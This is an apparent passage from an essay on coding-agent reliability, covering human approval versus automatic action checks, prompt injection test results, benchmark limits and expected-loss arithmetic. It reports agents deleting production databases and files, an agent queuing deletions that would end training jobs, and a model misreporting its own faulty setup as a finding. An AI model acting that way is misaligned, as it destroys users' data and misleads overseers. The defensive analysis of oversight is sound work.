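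The backup is also no use until someone restores it. Copying back a 2-terabyte database at 200 megabytes per second takes nearly three hours, and the shop is closed during that time. Regular test restorations onto a spare machine show how long recovery takes and whether the copy is complete. They would also have exposed a failure like the one in Wu's study of a personal assistant, where the backup had not worked for 60 days. Teams tend to skip these tests because they take staff time and a second machine.

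Even a perfect backup can't take back an email the agent has sent or customer data it has published. It also can't help much with damage that goes unnoticed for months, because by then all the recent copies contain it too.

### Whether approving every action protects anyone

A harness can also require a person to approve each command. In principle this would have prevented the deletion in every case so far, because none of these developers wanted it, but people stop reading the requests.

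Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

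Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code's default settings at the time also made everyone start with manual approval, which would produce part of the trend by itself.

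Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it asked for missing credentials or access, as the PocketOS agent should have done. The study can't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments, and Claude itself classified the sessions.

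Interrupting works well against an agent that is slowly going in the wrong direction, but it offers little protection against a fast deletion. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Shumer was watching closely enough to stop the command but still lost most of the files.

Newer data casts more doubt on having users approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Once per session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 937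 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives all four combinations:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, so adding a person raised the share stopped by little more than half a percentage point.

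Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, which is already low, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product does well, but neither fact easily explains why refusals fell during a session.

Approval also takes time. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, observes that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Many users had already stopped reviewing every command. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

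Willison (2026) stresses in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that an automatic check does not replace the other limits, because 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. The check can also block legitimate work. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action. Anthropic offers this as evidence that the check is useful, but it doesn't say how many of those actions were harmless. The check clearly helped in one incident inside Anthropic, when Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (the small units in which Kubernetes runs programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

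For high-stakes changes to production, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. This sits awkwardly beside a refusal rate of 13.6%, but rare decisions may get more attention than routine ones. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval and only 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison isn't clean, since a plan contains more to disagree with. Still, it makes sense to ask seldom and to make each request easy to judge. For the shop, a useful one might read:

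```text
Action:  delete 1,204,331 rows from the table "orders"
System:  PRODUCTION (customers are using it now)
Reason:  agent wants to clear old test data
Undo:    restore from backup, about 3 hours; last tested 4 days ago
```

The harness should use its own checks to fill in every part of an approval request except the reason. The real path and the real system are the most important details to show, because a person who sees only `rm -rf "$HOME"` or a long database address has to work out the danger alone. Approval gives little protection when it is routine, but it's worth keeping for the few actions that nobody can reverse.

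### Hostile text in what the agent reads

An attacker can also cause harm by placing instructions in something the agent will read, such as a support ticket, a log or the documentation of a software package. The model receives this text in the same context as the developer's request and may follow the instructions. Security researchers call this "prompt injection".

Trajectory Labs tested it for Anthropic with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's Auto-review and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date. The Claude result is also less certain than 720 attempts would suggest, because repeats of the same scenario are not independent tests. By the calculation used earlier for mutants, zero successes in 72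 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% on similar scenarios.

Installing a malicious package can look like an ordinary part of setting up a project, and Willison doubts that any automatic check could recognise the attack. It is safer to withhold data and tools that could do harm if the agent follows the wrong instructions. An agent with read-only access, keys with narrow permissions and no way to send data out can do little for an attacker even if the attack works.

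### Why a list of incidents does not give a failure rate

Adding up these cases would not show how dangerous coding agents are, because even a neutral list of incidents does not give a rate. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera benefits from a large number because it sells data security, including a product for controlling agents.

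If agents complete $N$ runs, a share $p$ of the runs cause damage, and a share $q$ of the damaging runs end up on the list, then the number of listed cases is

$$n = N \times p \times q$$

We know the list has 188 cases, but not how many runs it covers or what share of damaging runs became public. If it covers 100 million runs and includes every damaging one, the rate is about one in 530,000 runs. If it covers 1 million runs and only 1% of the damaging ones became public, the rate is 1.9%, which is 10,000 times higher. OpenAI's "extremely rarely" can't be converted into a rate either, because it came without a count of deletions or runs.

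The incidents that become public are also far from a random sample. A founder with many followers whose Mac is wiped gets international coverage, while a company that loses a database may prefer to keep quiet. Incident lists can also count the same event more than once or group several events as one. The AI Incident Database files Shumer's and Lemos's cases as separate incidents with four reports each, but largely the same news articles appear under both. It also groups later cases with the same cause, harm and system under the first one as "variants". The OECD entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence that the events happened.

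Company data can avoid some of these problems, but it has limits too. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had already flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate across all sessions is presumably much lower. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

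Anthropic's autonomy study took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its business customers' agents and other software built on its models. It classified 0.8% of them, about 8,000 calls, as irreversible. These are actions that nobody can take back, such as emailing a customer, and most of those emails were presumably fine. Calculating a failure rate would require checking what happened after each call.

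Case collections are still useful for learning how failures happen. One well-documented deletion can show that an access key meant for managing web addresses can also erase a database, and a company can search its own folders for such keys the same day. Cyera's 188 cases could point to similar risks, but each needs a traceable source, a date and a description of the agent's access before it supports any conclusion.

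## Measuring whether an agent is reliable enough for real work

Counting public incidents doesn't give a failure rate, so a team considering an agent usually starts with the agent's benchmark score. A score of 80% means that the agent's final code passed the tests on 80% of the benchmark's tasks, and the team wrote neither the tests nor the tasks. The score doesn't measure how easy the code is to maintain, what else the agent changed, how much the run cost, how long a person spent reviewing the work or whether a second run would produce the same result. It also counts a harmless bad patch and a deleted database equally, as one failure each.

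### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Tests check what code does, but maintainers also care how it is written because they will have to change it later. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the agent patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken project conventions. At that rate, an agent that scores 80% writes acceptable code for about 40% of the tasks. Maintainers also send back many patches written by people, so not all of that difference is specific to agents.

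An older test by METR (2025) gives a more detailed list of what can be wrong with a patch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of issues (±19 points). METR also checked each patch for missing tests or documentation, formatting and typing errors, and verbose, brittle or hard-to-read code. A patch counted as complete only if it had none of these faults. METR concluded that scoring by tests alone overestimates what agents can do. The model is long out of date, but a reviewer could still use the checklist.

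Poor structure matters more when an agent keeps building on its own code. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures how much the code's structure erodes and how wordy the code becomes over a series of extensions, and finds that these problems accumulate.

Benchmark tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives the example of a request to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function with a specific name, so many valid solutions fail because they don't have a function with that name.

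### Once in five attempts or five times in five

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one of } k \text{ succeeds}) = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all } k \text{ succeed}) = p^k$$

If an agent has a $p = 0.8$ chance of success on each of five independent attempts, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ chance of succeeding all five times.

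The first measure suits work where a program can pick out the one good answer, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check. On a production system, a single bad attempt may do damage, so the second measure is usually the relevant one.

But a benchmark score is an average over many tasks, and $0.8^5$ is correct only if every task has the same 80% chance of success. The next table shows three agents that all score 80% on 100 tasks.

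| Where the 80% comes from | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 80% of the time | 99.97% | 33% |
| 60 tasks always succeed, 40 succeed half the time | 99% | 61% |
| 80 tasks always succeed, 20 never do | 80% | 80% |

If an agent succeeds in 80% of runs on average, the chance that it succeeds in all five of five runs of a task could be anywhere from 33% to 80%, and only repeated runs of the same tasks can narrow that range. If the same 20% of tasks always fail, a team can learn to recognise them and give them to people, but if every task fails now and then, someone has to check every run.

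Few benchmarks report whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task. The AI data company Toloka does this for business software such as airline and bank systems. Its *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* gives each of 28 models five attempts at every task and counts a task as reliably solved only if all five leave the system in the right state. Claude Fable 5 led almost everywhere, but judging by the title, familiar weaknesses remained.

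Five runs are enough to compare models over many tasks but give little information about any single task. By the calculation used earlier for mutants, an agent that succeeds five times in a row on a task could still have a failure rate of up to 45% on it. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 successes in a row.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks on which the agent succeeds half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, each model attempts each task about eight times, and people do the same tasks to establish how long they take. METR then fits a curve to the results, which has the form

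$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the expert's time, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. An agent with a 40-hour horizon might need two hours for a task that takes an expert 40, because the horizon measures difficulty, not the agent's running time. It would also fail half of such tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

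METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and the results generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and the best models were becoming too capable for those tasks to measure well.

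Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length, called the horizon, doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. If they were all double the true times, the horizon would also be double its true value, an error equal to 3.6 months of progress.

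METR assesses messy work separately, using new judgement tasks that a program can't grade. Instead, people grade the results or compare them with human work. METR's staff couldn't use any of the evaluations that models designed for them, but Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". There are too few of these tasks to establish a trend, so the working-week figure covers only tasks with a checkable answer. Repairing an outage falls between the two kinds of task, because anyone can check whether customers can search the shop again, but deciding whether a fix is safe to deploy takes judgement.

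The doubling time also makes progress look smoother than it is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

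### OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a comparison with less tidy work, the tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%.

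OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, an increase in the share of easy tasks from 26% to 72% would raise the overall completion rate from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely in seven months, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

Success also varied with the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The serving code is closer to a live system, so a team that runs a live system should probably expect a success rate below the 46% average.

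Applying METR's curve to the October rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands, gives $\beta \approx 0.46$ and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, compared with a working week on METR's own tasks. The 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. Ramez Naam, an investor whose analysis Faisal describes, also got 16 minutes for OpenAI, and nine minutes for Google. Naam calculated that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times higher for OpenAI and 33 times higher for Google.

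A fit to two points is rough, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss. Researchers' requests are probably vaguer than METR's task descriptions, and the work may depend on code and decisions that the agent hasn't seen. The curve is also unreliable at high success rates. With the same $\beta$, it gives an absurd eight-second horizon for 99% success, so a team that needs 99% has to measure it directly.

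Even a 46% success rate can save time if the review is short. Let $T$ be the time a person would need for the task, $q$ the chance that the agent's result is usable, and $r$ the time spent describing the task and reviewing the result. If the person redoes failed tasks from scratch, delegating saves time when

$$qT > r$$

For a three-hour task, $r$ has to stay below 83 minutes if the chance of success is 46%, and below 45 minutes if it is 25%. The calculation assumes that the reviewer spots every failure, which is optimistic because reviewers often miss wrong patches.

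Reviewing is likely to become the bottleneck. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent eight hours only reviewing would have 84 minutes for each workday of agent work. Interviewed researchers complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' research judgement. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

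Users still find the agents extremely useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. An agent that fails half of its tasks can be very valuable where failures do little harm and experts check the results. Much research meets these conditions, but a live payment system does not.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

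Epoch AI tests models on its own work and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. The first round, in October, tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a list of requirements, and the score is the share that the result meets. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. A manager would reject or send back a result that scored 65%.

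In November, Hong again reported on six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the work tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index had matched the task results more closely a month earlier, when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had index scores of 166 and 164 and each scored 65% on the tasks.

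A combined index can also hide differences that matter to a software team. Lee split those scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra's lead came from mathematics, where it scored 170, while Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering, 167 to 164.

No model met the employee standard on any task in November, not even Fable 5.2, which scored 82%. A task passes only if the result meets every requirement, so a model can score well and still pass few tasks. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model had an 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. With a 65% chance, it would do so about 1% of the time. The 17-point gap matters a good deal to someone who has to correct the results, but it isn't yet enough to let anyone stop checking them.

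The faults were mostly failures of judgement. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any team that lets a model grade its own results. Such faults can build on each other. In an example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the tested models instead of a mistake in its own setup. An agent on a production system would make the same mistake if it read a fault in its own monitoring as an outage.

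Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

Freelance work shows a similar gap between partial and complete success. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges considered Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of paid projects, such as web apps, animations and architectural drawings. The best agent reached 2.5% when the benchmark appeared. Most of these projects involve little code, so for coding agents the increase is more informative than the score itself.

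### Speed with an agent

A usable patch doesn't guarantee that the developer finished sooner. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* describes METR's best-known experiment, in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they used models from early 2025. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is out of date. METR has also explored using transcripts of agents' work to estimate the time saved. This is quicker than an experiment, but someone has to guess how long each task would have taken without the agent.

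The most recent estimate, reported by The Rundown AI, covers all of Anthropic. METR found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI assistance explains most of the acceleration, but METR had no control group. Faster progress in building models also doesn't measure how many minutes an agent saves a developer who is fixing a shop's search page.

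### The person giving the instructions

The same agent can be more reliable for one user than for another. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the work moved closer to production. Operating software, including deploying and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

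Claude used the transcript to rate each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. A session counted as a verified success if the user apparently achieved the goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. The comparison adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

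| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Troubled sessions with at least partial success | 60% | 80–81% |
| Troubled sessions abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a team doesn't necessarily need its top specialist to direct an agent. Having a software job mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

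Many sessions leave no hard evidence of whether they succeeded, so the low rates of verified success don't mean that two thirds of sessions failed. The effect of expertise may also be smaller than it looks. Claude judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify, and a user who asks for tests is more likely to leave a passing test in the transcript. Some of the link between expertise and verified success therefore comes from how the two were defined. The difference in abandoned sessions doesn't depend on passing tests, so it is harder to explain away. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

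Someone who knows the system can state the goal precisely, notice an implausible result and redirect an agent that is stuck. A trial conducted by the vendor's engineers or the company's best developer may therefore predict little about how the agent will perform when an alert triggers it at 3 a.m. and nobody is there to correct it.

### Measures for a team's own tasks

Some companies already let automatic checks decide what reaches production. In a survey covered by Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, 56% of organisations with autonomous agents allowed this for certain changes or planned to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier. Some of the drop may come from different respondents, since opinion seldom changes that fast, but a checking system still needs evidence that it works before anyone relies on it.

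A team can get better evidence from its own history. It can take 40 resolved tickets, restore the code and a copy of the system to the state before each fix, and run the agent five times on each. The tickets should be ones the agent cannot look up, and the people who will use the agent should write the requests. A few tasks should be impossible without help, as in ImpasseBench, to show whether the agent stops and asks. For every run, the team can record:

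| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Whether a maintainer would merge the patch unchanged |
| Consistency | Whether all five runs on the task succeeded |
| Human time | Minutes spent on the request, the review and corrections |
| Side effects | Changes outside the task and any harm to users, as in SRE-Marathon |
| Running cost | Money spent, including work after the first correct patch (the termination lag) |
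| Severity | The damage if nobody had caught the mistake |

Forty tasks are too few to show which of two agents with similar scores is better. If one agent solves 80% of them, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so another agent that solves 85% may be no better. Running each task more times shows how consistent an agent is, but only adding more tasks would make the average much more precise.

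### Expected loss

Severity can reverse the ranking of two agents. The expected loss of a run adds up the possible failures, each weighted by its probability:

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_i p_i \times D_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of failure $i$ and $D_i$ is the damage it does. Suppose a correct repair is worth $50 to the shop, a harmless failure wastes $20 of a developer's time, and destroyed customer data costs $50,000. Running and reviewing costs are the same for both agents.

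| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct repair | 90% | 80% |
| Harmless failure | 9.8% | 19.98% |
| Destroyed data | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Average value of repairs | $45.00 | $40.00 |
| Expected loss from harmless failures | $1.96 | $4.00 |
| Expected loss from destroyed data | $100.00 | $10.00 |
| Net result per run | −$56.96 | $26.00 |

Agent A would beat Agent B on any benchmark, but using it would lose the shop about $57 per run. Agent B is worth using even though it fails twice as often.

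The result also depends on the safeguards around the agents. If a tested backup reduces the damage from destroyed data to $2,000, A earns $39.04 per run and B earns $35.60. They earn the same amount when the damage is about $3,900. A team that limits what an agent can destroy can therefore choose the one that solves more tasks.

The probabilities of rare disasters are the least reliable part of the calculation. In the trial with 40 tickets and 200 runs, Agent A would have a 67% chance of destroying nothing, and the team would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it destroy something at least once. Near misses are more common, so the team should also count how often each agent tries a dangerous command that the sandbox blocks.

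An average also doesn't show whether the shop could survive a single bad run. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of losing the data at least once is about 86% with Agent A and 18% with Agent B. If the shop couldn't survive one such loss, the owner shouldn't give either agent credentials that allow it to delete the data.
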